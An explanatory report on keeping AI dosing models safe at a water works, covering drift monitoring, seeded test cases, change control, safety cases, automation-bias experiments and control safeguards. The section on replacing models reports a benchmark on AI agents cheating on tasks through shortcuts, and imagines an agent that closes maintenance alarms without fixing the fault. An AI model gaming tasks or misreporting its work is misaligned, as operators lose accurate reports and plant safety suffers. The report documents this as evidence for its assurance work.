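Drift can happen suddenly, build up over years or recur with the seasons. Monitors that compare each week with the week before are especially likely to miss gradual drift, because little changes in any one week. Comparing each week with the period in which the model passed its tests avoids this problem, but seasonal changes then cause false alarms unless that period covers a full year.

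### Three ways to watch for drift

Monitoring starts with records. CISA asks operators to log each AI component's inputs and outputs and list the other components that rely on it. The log should identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, an engineer investigating an unusual dose may not be able to tell whether the model or a person set it.

Watching the inputs means comparing current sensor readings with those on which engineers tested the model. The works can do this within minutes and without knowing the right dose. This check can catch the new river and probably the faulty sensor, but not the weakened chlorine solution. It will also flag many harmless changes.

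Watching the outputs means looking for doses that are unusual for the model. CISA gives the example of a system that predicts equipment downtime, with statistical process control to pick out abnormal predictions and a display on the existing control-room screens. A common rule raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the average. If hourly doses were independent and followed a normal distribution, that rule would give about 24 false alarms a year for a model that was working correctly. It could still miss a model that keeps recommending its usual doses when the water needs a much larger or smaller one.

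CISA expects operators to move from fixed limits to more sophisticated anomaly detection as they gain experience. Operators that do so should also keep the fixed limits, because an anomaly detector trained on data can itself drift and miss harmful changes.

The third approach is to compare the model's outputs with what turned out to be right. For an ordinary dose, staff can do this as soon as the water reaches the analyser. If measured chlorine stays below the forecast for several hours, they have detected the weakened solution, whatever the cause. This comparison gives the most direct evidence of the three approaches, and it is also fast enough for frequent events.

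It is slow where events are rare. Suppose the works has another model that warns of pollution coming down the river. It used to catch 80% of pollution events and now catches 60%. The engineers want no more than a 5% chance of declaring a fall when none has happened, and an 80% chance of noticing this one. The number of events they need is approximately

n = [1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 29

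The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. The engineers would declare a fall if the model missed ten or more of 29 events. At ten events a year, collecting 29 takes nearly three years. By then the weakened model will have missed about 12 events, while the original would have missed six. A smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, would take about 109 events, or 11 years, to detect.

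Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that someone finds out about the events the model missed. If the works relies only on the model to detect pollution, missed events never enter the records and the detection rate appears to be 100%. The works needs an independent source of data, such as laboratory samples taken on a fixed schedule.

### Seeded cases and parallel running

Engineers can get evidence faster by feeding recordings of past pollution, or realistic simulations of it, into a copy of the model that has no connection to the plant. With 29 of these test cases a month, the works could notice the fall from 80% to 60% in one month instead of three years.

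Seeded cases become outdated, however. Replaying the same recordings reveals an error in a software update, but doesn't test whether a new kind of pollution, absent from the recordings, would be detected. The works should add cases from recent incidents and near misses, including those at other sites. It should also withhold some cases from the vendor, since a model trained on the test cases can pass without improving. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, keeps its test items private for this reason.

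A replay also skips the sensors and cables, so it is a partial test, like moving a valve part of the way. The works still needs to put a known sample through the real instrument and follow the reading to the model.

Parallel running tests a new model in live conditions. The new model receives the same readings as the one in service and recommends a dose, but its recommendation does not control the pump. Staff investigate each large difference between the two models' doses. This quickly exposes missing data, unit errors and poor performance in ordinary weeks.

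Parallel running cannot show how the plant would respond to the new model's doses, because nobody carries them out. It is also weak evidence about rare errors. If the model makes no dangerous recommendations in three months, the works can conclude with 95% confidence only that it makes fewer than 12 a year. The works' calculation allows 0.5 a year to get past staff. Showing that the model makes fewer than 0.5 a year before staff review would take six years of parallel running. The difficult cases therefore have to come from seeding, and a few weeks of parallel running can check the rest.

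### Changing a model in service

Change control is the procedure for deciding which changes need fresh assessment before they go live. It has to cover more than the model file. Thapa and colleagues count data sources, the code that prepares the data, reference documents, software libraries, hardware and cloud services as part of the AI supply chain. At the works, changing how the software fills gaps in the flow readings could alter the dose as much as replacing the model would.

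Freezing a version means recording all of these parts and allowing none of them to change without approval. With a model that runs on the vendor's computers, the contract must say how long the vendor will keep each version available. An update could then go through these stages:

1. The vendor gives notice, explains what has changed and supplies its test results.
2. The works runs its seeded cases on the new version, away from the plant.
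3. The new version runs in parallel with the old one for several weeks.
4. One site adopts the new version while the others keep the old one.
5. The remaining sites follow, and each keeps the old version ready to restore.

The fourth stage limits how many people a bad update can hurt, but it cannot detect every bad update. Suppose an update raises the number of dangerous doses that get past staff from 0.5 to 5 a year. After three months at one site, there is still a 29% chance that no such dose has occurred.

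Rollback, which restores the old version, is the remedy for a bad update. It doesn't help when the river has changed, because the old version has the same weakness. It may also reopen a security hole that the update closed. When a security fix is urgent, the works can return to conventional dosing while it tests the new version, so that it runs neither a vulnerable model nor an untested one.

An operator can control when updates are installed only if the vendor cannot install them itself. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and outsiders have no standing access to its network. Updates then enter the plant when the operator fetches them. Attackers also have fewer chances to tamper with updates, which Thapa and colleagues list as one way to corrupt a grid operator's AI assistant.

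### When one model replaces another

Replacing the model altogether reopens the assessment, even if the vendor stays the same. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by taking shortcuts to a good score instead of doing the work as intended. The test is one of 17 in a tracker the company launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and averages results across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, cheated in 62.8%, according to the French report *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*.

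These percentages show that a company's name is poor evidence about a particular model. They do not predict how often an agent would cheat at the water works, because the scenarios did not involve plants. An operator that tested an agent built on Neon and later moved to Flash, perhaps because it was cheaper or faster, could not rely on the earlier tests. An agent that clears maintenance alarms, for example, might start closing them without fixing the fault. The contract should therefore name the exact model behind a product and treat any substitute as a new system.

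### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators had to find a way to control updates without reviewing each one from the beginning. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. In guidance it finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends three parts for devices that use AI. A similar plan for the dosing model might look like this:

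| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain once a year on new readings from the same sensors, with the same range of doses |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test against fixed criteria and release the update | Pass every seeded case that the old version passed, then run in parallel for six weeks |
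| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better accuracy in the new season, but possible loss of accuracy in floods, so a third of the seeded cases are floods |

A version that fails the criteria does not go into use. A change outside the plan, such as adding a sensor or letting the model control the pump directly, generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The plan is useful because the manufacturer commits to the criteria before it knows the results, when it has less reason to loosen them.

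The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a comparable rule for systems that keep learning in service. Changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

The approach works less well for a plant. A manufacturer of software that reads X-rays may have thousands of stored images with confirmed diagnoses, and can retest a new version overnight. A water company has few recorded floods to test against, so its pass mark is less demanding than it looks. Most operators also have no regulator that would approve such a plan for a dosing model. They can write the plan into the contract and have their own safety engineer approve it, but that engineer works for the company that wants the update. FDA approval shows that the agency found a plan adequate, not that updates made under such plans have been safe.

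### Freeze or update

The case for freezing a model is that all earlier tests and years of operation still count as evidence about the version in use. If 20 plants ran the same frozen version without a dangerous error, they would need less than four months to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur less than 0.5 times a year at each plant. If the version changed every month, the count would restart each time and they would never reach that point. Freezing also prevents a vendor's mistake or an attacker's corrupted data from reaching a plant through an update.

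Supporters of frequent updates argue that leaving a model unchanged does not keep the system stable, because the conditions it operates in still change. CISA likewise recommends continuously refining models with new plant data. The vendor may also stop supporting an old version, and one large update after five years is harder to test than five small ones.

With its other layers intact, the water works meets its target as long as no more than one dangerous dose a year gets past staff, twice the current estimate of 0.5. If drift raised that figure by 20% a year, a frozen model would reach the limit after nearly four years. An update that tripled the figure to 1.5 would exceed the limit on the first day. On these figures, a model frozen for a year and retested before each update is the safer choice where conditions change slowly. Where they change within weeks, as with a new water source, the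 works should return to the fallback and retrain the model instead of waiting for the annual update.

This argument is weaker for software that only drafts reports or searches manuals. An error there does little harm, and staff benefit from improvements straight away. The works can let the vendor update such tools at any time, provided the tools cannot affect the plant.

### Indicators for the assumptions

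The calculation for the water works rests on assumptions that can become false without any accident. Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argues that operators should derive leading indicators from such assumptions. These are warning signs that an assumption has failed or is weakening. She contrasts them with general measures, such as counts of minor injuries, which may have no connection to how a major accident would happen.

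UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, has a similar device called a safety performance indicator. It ties a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. The works could use these indicators:

| Assumption | What to measure | When to review |
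|---|---|---|
| Only 0.5 dangerous doses a year get past staff | Doses that the hard limit blocks | Two in a year |
| The trip has 0.02 hidden failures a year and a yearly test | Failed or overdue proof tests | Any |
| Staff respond correctly to nine alarms in ten | Drills in which staff close the valve in time | Three failures in ten drills |
| The model and the trip share no sensor | Changes to wiring, software or calibration that affect both | Any |
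| The water is like the water in the tests | Hours outside the tested range | More than 20 in a month |

Each threshold is a compromise between needless reviews and missed problems. If the estimate of 0.5 is right, the hard limit will block two doses by chance in fewer than one year in ten, so needless reviews will be rare. But if the true figure has doubled, the chance of seeing two in a given year is still less than one in four. A single works has far fewer such events to learn from than a vehicle maker, which can collect them from thousands of cars.

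Recommendations that staff reject are more frequent, so they give an earlier signal. If staff normally reject 20 a year, a doubling would stand out within about six months. A fall in rejections is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or staff may have stopped checking its recommendations. Inserting an occasional bad recommendation during a supervised exercise would help show which has happened.

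Indicators cover only the assumptions someone has written down. Managers can also make an indicator look better without making the plant safer, for instance by scheduling every drill for the day shift. It helps if the person who reports the numbers has no bonus that depends on them.

### Keeping the safety case current

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the works, the main claim would be that a harmful overdose reaches customers less than once in 10,000 years. Claims about the model, the hard limit, the trip and the alarm would support it, each with its own tests and records.

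British law requires the largest chemical sites to review their safety reports at least every five years, and sooner if circumstances change. That interval suits steel tanks, but an AI model updated annually could change five times between reviews. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases" in 2015 to address this problem. Operating data would feed into the safety argument, so that engineers could see which claims the evidence no longer supported and respond.

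Suppose the trip fails its yearly test, and the manufacturer then reports that the relay fails 0.06 times a year instead of 0.02. The PFD becomes 0.03 and the overdose frequency 0.00015, which is above the target. The safety case shows which claim has failed and how to restore it. Testing every six months would lower the PFD to 0.015 and the frequency to 0.000075. Without a written argument, the technician would probably replace the relay and keep the yearly test.

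Software can update the numbers in a safety case, but it should not decide by itself that the case still holds. Frequent small revisions make it easy to explain away one bad result after another. An engineer who did not write the argument should therefore periodically check the whole argument, and have the authority to switch the AI off.

### Who does the upkeep

The vendor knows how it trained the model and what it changed, while the operator knows the river, the sensors and the staff. CISA compares their relationship to cloud computing, where supplier and customer each have defined duties, and recommends regular review meetings that include the vendor. The duties need to be in writing before anything goes wrong. In the grid scenario that Thapa and colleagues describe, the response suffers partly because the division of responsibility between vendor and operator is unclear.

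Operators and vendors often disagree over data. A vendor can watch for drift more easily if it receives the plant's readings, but CISA notes that operators may not want vendors to train on data that reveal sensitive information. A plant that withholds its readings has to do the monitoring itself or have the vendor supply a tool that runs on site and sends out only summaries. Someone on the staff must understand that tool, which is a burden for a small company.

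The following schedule lists these tasks for the water works. The intervals and limits are examples, and another plant would have to derive its own.

| Task | Owner | Interval | Return to the fallback if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare inputs with the tested range | Process engineer | Continuous, with a weekly review | A main input stays outside the range for an hour |
| Compare measured chlorine with the forecast | Control-room staff | Continuous | The difference exceeds the limit for ten minutes |
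| Run the seeded cases | Process engineer | Monthly and before each update | The model gives an unsafe dose in a case it used to pass |
| Put a known sample through both analysers | Maintenance technician | Monthly | Either reading is outside its tolerance |
| Test the whole trip, including stopping the pump | Instrument engineer | Yearly and after repairs | The test fails or is a month overdue |
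| Send an excessive dose command to the hard limit | Control engineer | Yearly and after any change to the controller | The limit lets the command through |
| Practise the alarm response | Shift manager | Every six months for each shift | A shift fails twice in a row, until it has retrained |
| Give notice of updates and known faults | Vendor | 30 days before an update, one day after finding a fault | The version changes without notice, or the fault could cause a dangerous dose |
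| Review the indicators and the safety case | Safety manager | Yearly and after any breach | A claim fails and no other control makes up for it |
| Run the plant on conventional dosing | Control-room staff | One day a month | See below |

The last task also gives staff practice at running the plant without the model. If conventional dosing fails its monthly run, the works cannot switch to it until it is repaired. The works may keep the model running in the meantime, with an extra person to test samples by hand and enough treated water in storage to close the outlet while they work. This is the fault to fix first, because the other triggers in the table are of no use until the repair is finished.

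## Experiments on human judgement and automatic monitors

The maintenance schedule at the water works depends on managers reading the risk register correctly, control-room staff noticing a bad dose, and monitors reacting when the river changes. Researchers have tested versions of all three tasks. Their participants were mostly members of the public, students and radiologists, so an operator has to judge how far each result applies to its own staff.

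### Reading a risk matrix

The case against risk matrices is mostly mathematical and concerns where risks end up on the grid. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand a matrix that someone else has filled in.

In the first of two randomised online experiments, 1,426 British adults learned about hypothetical flood risks from either a short text or one of three matrices. They then answered 18 questions comparing the risks, such as which risk's likelihood had fallen the most. People with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those with the text averaged 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner averaged 7.75, which was significantly better than the text group but still less than half of the questions.

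One difficulty was the likelihood scale, in which each band represented probabilities about five times as high as the band below. Many matrices label their bands 1 to 5, as if the steps were equal. In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, some people saw those labels and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the first set and 10.4 with the second, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the new labels directly.

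The water works could make this change at no cost. If each band on its matrix covers a factor of ten, the labels should be 1, 10 and 100. The change also helps companies that multiply likelihood by severity. On linear five-point scales, a very likely but minor event scores 5 (5 × 1), while an event in the middle of both scales scores 9 (3 × 3). If both scales rise fivefold per band, the new labels give both events the same score of 625 (625 × 1 and 25 × 25). Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers can make a rough estimate look more precise than it is.

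Most participants had no experience of risk matrices, and each matrix showed only one or two risks. A safety manager with 40 risks on a page might do better or worse. The questions also had known answers, so the experiments can't show whether analysts put real risks in the right cells.

Colour can distort decisions too. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge University group behind these experiments, reports in a leaflet that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. At the works, a manager might pay to move a minor risk from yellow to green instead of reducing the overdose risk by a larger amount, because the overdose risk would stay yellow. The centre recommends leaving colour out when a matrix is meant to inform rather than persuade.

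Assessors may also disagree about how likely an event is before they place it on the matrix. Sutherland and colleagues cite intelligence analysts whose interpretations of "serious possibility" ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. Two engineers who both call an overdose "rare" could differ by much more than a factor of four, because they have little experience of rare events to compare. If each engineer writes down a frequency before the meeting, they can at least see the disagreement.

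### Language models as hazard analysts

An operator short of specialists might ask a language model to rate its risks. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) gave the same cybersecurity scenarios to 50 professionals and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models' ratings averaged 1.66 points lower than the professionals' on a scale from 0 to 10.

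Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but this depends on the professionals' ratings being right, and the professionals may have been too pessimistic. The effect of the gap between the models' and professionals' ratings depends on how the operator uses the models' ratings. If a model rated every risk 1.66 points too low, it would still rank them correctly. But if the operator sent only risks rated above 7 to the board, the board would not see those with a true rating between 7 and 8.66.

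Finding hazards is a harder test than rating them. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a plant's drawings, asks what would happen if, for example, there were too much flow or none, and records causes, consequences and safeguards. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared HAZOP worksheets that four models produced from one plant drawing with an expert's worksheet. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can evidently use the right vocabulary and still describe accidents that make no sense for the plant.

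The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, so nearly all the expense is in checking the output. The most productive model generated 34 scenarios per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, only about 13 of them would be valid, and an engineer would have to find them. The models' safeguards were also mostly procedures, which are near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls.

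These models included GPT-4o, which is now old. Current models would probably produce far more valid scenarios, but the list could still be incomplete. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues) used ChatGPT to apply STPA, the method that looks for unsafe control actions, to car braking and electricity demand management. Prompts written specifically for STPA produced more relevant results, but ChatGPT's analyses were generally less comprehensive than those the researchers compared them with.

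An engineer who reviews a model's list can delete what is wrong but may not think of what is missing. It is safer for the team to make its own list first and then see what the model adds. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) studied a portable system for producing drinking water, a case close to that of the water works. Experts on the system reviewed the model's output for coverage as well as accuracy, which is a better test than similarity of wording.

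### Control-room staff with AI advice

In the closest experiments to a real control room, people handle faults in a simulated chemical plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. The plant made formaldehyde. The researchers split the volunteers into four groups, each with more help than the last:

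- The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures.
- The second also had alarm prioritisation, which filters out less important alarms.
- The third had its procedures on screen.
- The fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its possible consequences and gave a short list of steps for the current situation.

The table compares the fourth group with the third, so the only difference is the AI. Each had 21 people.

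| Fault | Difficulty | Significant differences with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails in a tank | Low | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, better overall performance |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Medium | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings, less serious consequences |
| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | High | More alarms acknowledged |

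The AI helped least with the hardest fault. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes it would take a colleague in the field to repair the cooling. The AI group did not do significantly better at this.

In each of the three scenarios, the advice also had no significant effect on the share of people who failed to control the plant, but the groups were too small to settle the question. An experiment needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 40% to 20%.

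Alarm prioritisation, which needs no AI, seemed to help with the hardest fault. The second group had fewer failures than the first (p = 0.034), although it set the cooling less accurately. The researchers ran about 30 tests on these two groups, so one or two would probably be significant by chance. The result is still a reason for an operator to prioritise its alarms before it buys an AI adviser, because prioritised alarms help staff with or without one.

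*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator to compare 47 people with and without AI advice. The AI group reacted faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the plant recovered about equally often in both groups, and the group without AI scored higher for overall performance. The paper's summary mentions better situational awareness (people's grasp of what the plant is doing), but the AI group scored lower on this in the detailed comparison. Both papers come from one research project and may share participants, so they are not independent confirmations.

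Eye-tracking suggests a reason for these mixed results. People with the AI looked more at its suggestion and less at the written procedure. This saves time when the suggestion is good, but someone who has followed instructions may understand the fault less well if something else goes wrong. Abbas and colleagues also describe a nuclear study in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors with a decision aid, so the benefit varies with the aid and the task.

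In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to use either a chatbot based on a language model or a dashboard of charts for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot reduced mental workload overall and saved time on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither tool was consistently more accurate. A plant that adds a chatbot should therefore keep its existing screens, where staff can see several readings at once and check the chatbot's answer.

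### When the advice is wrong

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal, so their experiment can't show how people respond to bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this with 27 radiologists. They read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

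| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Experience reduced this bias among radiologists, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the machine's suggestion was wrong. The study compared good suggestions with bad ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

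*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced readers. Each group supplied only 30 of these ratings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by false AI marks, especially given the mammogram results.

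An unaided comparison matters because people make mistakes without AI too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone. The effect of the AI is the difference between the error rates with and without it.

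Experimenters also choose how often the AI is wrong. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of simulated medical emergencies with 35 participants, the simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure over-reliance without making people distrust the system. This is a sensible way to study how people respond to errors, but it exaggerates how often errors occur.

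The frequency of errors has a large effect on the average result. Let *r* be the share of cases that people get right with good advice, *w* the share they get right with bad advice, and *e* the share of advice that is bad. Their overall accuracy is

(1 − e) × r + e × w

Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct (*r*) and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong (*w*). With 12 bad suggestions planted in 40, this gives an overall accuracy of 62%. If only one suggestion in 50 were bad and the radiologists responded in the same way, their accuracy would be 79%. If they got 70% right on their own, the AI would therefore lower their accuracy in the experiment but raise it in practice at the one-in-50 rate. The break-even point would be about one bad suggestion in six.

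For rare, severe accidents, however, *w* matters more than the average. The earlier calculation for the water works assumed that the model produces one dangerous dose a year and that the night-shift employee catches half of such doses. If the employee caught only 20%, as the inexperienced radiologists did, 0.8 dangerous doses a year would get past review instead of 0.5. With the hard limit, the analyser trip and an independent alarm response still in place, overdoses would rise from one in 20,000 years to one in 12,500, which still meets the target of one in 10,000. A works that relied on review alone would have an overdose every 15 months on average.

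The 20% figure comes from mammograms, where the evidence is a faint pattern that even specialists interpret differently. A chlorine dose five times the usual one is much easier to notice. A dose 30% too high during a flood may be no easier to notice than the pattern on a mammogram, unless someone tests the water by hand.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it. False alarms did not increase. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

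The trial is compatible with the experiments on bad advice because they measured different things. The trial's AI made its natural errors, and the result is the net effect of all the cases in which it helped or misled the radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the AI is wrong. A system can therefore do well in a trial even if its users perform badly when it makes a mistake.

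*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software in the trial sorted mammograms by risk, sending low- and intermediate-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support. Their attention therefore shifted to the cases most likely to be cancer. The total reading workload still fell, by 44% in interim results, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. Because the researchers compared two complete ways of working, the result can't show how much of the gain came from the sorting and how much from the decision support.

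The mix of cases in experiments can also differ from that in routine practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how radiologists respond to AI and to a high proportion of cancers. Half the women whose mammograms they used had cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. Readers who expect cancer in half the cases may judge a doubtful shadow differently from readers who rarely see cancer.

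A water works could use the trial's division of labour. One person could approve doses close to the conventional setting, and a second person could test a sample by hand before approving an unusual dose. But a dangerous dose that looks ordinary would get less scrutiny than before. The works could reduce this risk by also sending a random selection of ordinary doses to the second person.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not sway their first opinion or lead them to drop a suspicion. If the AI's risk score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than conventional reading. At the works, staff would choose a dose before seeing the model's recommendation, and test by hand if the two differed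 greatly. This takes longer, but it gives the works two separate judgements.

Both arrangements suit screening better than a control room. A radiologist can usually wait for a second opinion, and a woman has further tests before treatment. Screening programmes also handle thousands of similar cases and eventually learn which women had cancer. Control-room staff may have ten minutes, no colleague, and a fault that nobody at the plant has seen before. The trial is good evidence that people and AI together can outperform people alone on a well-defined, repeated task. It is much weaker evidence about emergencies, which the simulator studies resemble more closely, although they tested only small groups of students.

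### Tests of drift monitors

Researchers test a drift monitor by running it on recorded or simulated data that contain a known change. They count how often it detects the change, how long it takes, and how many alarms it raises when nothing has changed. Such tests are practical in hospitals, which store large numbers of images. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used real images in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*.

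*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* combines a detector for unfamiliar images with control charts, which factories use to detect when a process departs from normal. It simulated 60 days of monitoring with 100 images a day. The method distinguished chest X-rays from other X-rays, adult patients from children, and images in one collection from those in another. These are large changes, and a hospital would probably notice a switch from chest X-rays to another type without software.

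The usual limit of three standard deviations shows why smaller changes are harder. If a chart applies it to one average a day, and the averages are independent and normally distributed, the results are as follows:

| Shift in the daily average | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | 370 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 2.3% | 44 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 16% | 6 days |
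| 3 standard deviations | 50% | 2 days |

In a 60-day test, this chart would miss the smallest shift a quarter of the time. It would raise at least one false alarm in 15% of tests with no shift. A detection rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report the size of the change and the false alarm rate.

Averaging often helps hospitals detect small shifts more than it helps plants. An average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much as a single image, so small shifts are easier to detect. The works has 24 hourly readings a day, and each closely resembles the one before, so averaging them helps much less. A monitor tuned on hospital images would need retuning on the plant's data.

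Some harmful changes involve no unfamiliar inputs. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of software that screens for diabetic eye disease. The software may perform well on a varied test set and then be used mainly at hospitals with poorer imaging. If it is right for 95% of good images and 70% of poor ones, its overall accuracy is 90% when a fifth of the images are poor and 80% when three-fifths are. Every image resembles some in the test set, so a detector that checks images one at a time has nothing unusual to flag. A monitor has to compare the overall mix of images with the mix in the test set. At the works, a wet year could have the same effect by increasing the hours of cloudy water.

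One statistic for comparing whole samples is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let *x* and *x′* be random readings from the test period, *y* and *y′* random readings from the current period, and *k* a score for how similar two readings are. Then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The result is close to zero when the two periods are alike, because readings from different periods are then as similar as readings from the same one. It grows as the periods diverge. It uses only the readings, so it measures how much they differ between periods, not whether the model has become less accurate.

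*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, distinguishes changes that a monitor can detect from those that matter for the task and those that do harm. In water treatment, a new flow meter that reports more decimal places might be easy to detect but make no difference to the dose. A slightly faulty turbidity sensor might barely change the statistics but still cause bad doses in a flood. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on harmful changes, in this case in clinical data, and how to correct for them.

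The works can test its own monitor because it learns soon after each dose how much chlorine was in the water. An engineer could list every period in the past three years when measured chlorine strayed from the model's forecast, then run the monitor on the stored sensor readings. Suppose there were 12 such periods, and the monitor raised an alarm during nine of them and on 51 other occasions. It would have detected 75% of the periods (95% confidence interval about 43% to 95%), and 85% of its alarms would have been false.

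That might still be useful if each alarm led only to a hand test of the water. Retraining the model after every alarm would be a mistake, because it would usually replace a tested model with a less tested one for no reason. The engineer should also record the delay before each alarm, because an alarm two hours after the bad doses began would count as a detection even though the water might already have left the works.

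### Years without a dangerous error

After the first ten images in Dratsch's experiment, about one in every three or four suggestions was bad. If the dosing model recommends a dose every hour and makes one dangerous recommendation a year, staff see more than 8,700 acceptable recommendations for each dangerous one. An experiment with that rate would need about a year of each participant's time to observe one response to a dangerous recommendation.

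Short experiments may underestimate how much people over-rely on AI. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes a study in which people relied too heavily on AI recommendations, and more so as the session went on. The researchers had expected this in a long, tiring session, so it is unclear whether the same happens over years of normal shifts. In another of their studies, pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly but also rejected checking every recommendation, and staff who approve a dose every hour may well feel the same.

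The bias could also go the other way. Participants in a simulator know that nobody will be hurt, and students have less experience than staff who have run the same plant for 20 years. Experienced staff may spot an odd dose at once. But they may lose that ability if the model chooses every dose for them, and an afternoon in a simulator is too short to show that loss.

An operator can collect some of the missing evidence itself by inserting bad recommendations into supervised exercises, with the pump disconnected from the model. If five shifts each face one a month, the works will have 60 results after a year. If staff catch 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 37% to 63%. That would be better evidence for the works' calculation than any figure from radiology. The exercises should come at unpredictable times, including at night. If staff check more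 carefully because they know about the tests, the measured rate applies only while the tests continue.

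## Records from systems in use

Some AI systems have controlled real equipment long enough to go through winter weather, maintenance shutdowns and changes of staff, which an afternoon in a simulator leaves out. For industrial plants, however, most published accounts come from the company that built the AI, which chose what to report.

### Google's cooling systems

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres. Staff said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the companies gave the AI direct control. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the result. Every five minutes the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted action to the data centre.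 Google listed eight safeguards:

- The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence.
- Two separate checks compare each action with safety limits, one in the cloud and one in the data centre's own control system.
- The cloud system and the data centre stay in constant communication.
- Software continuously monitors whether the AI is breaking a limit.
- If it does, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
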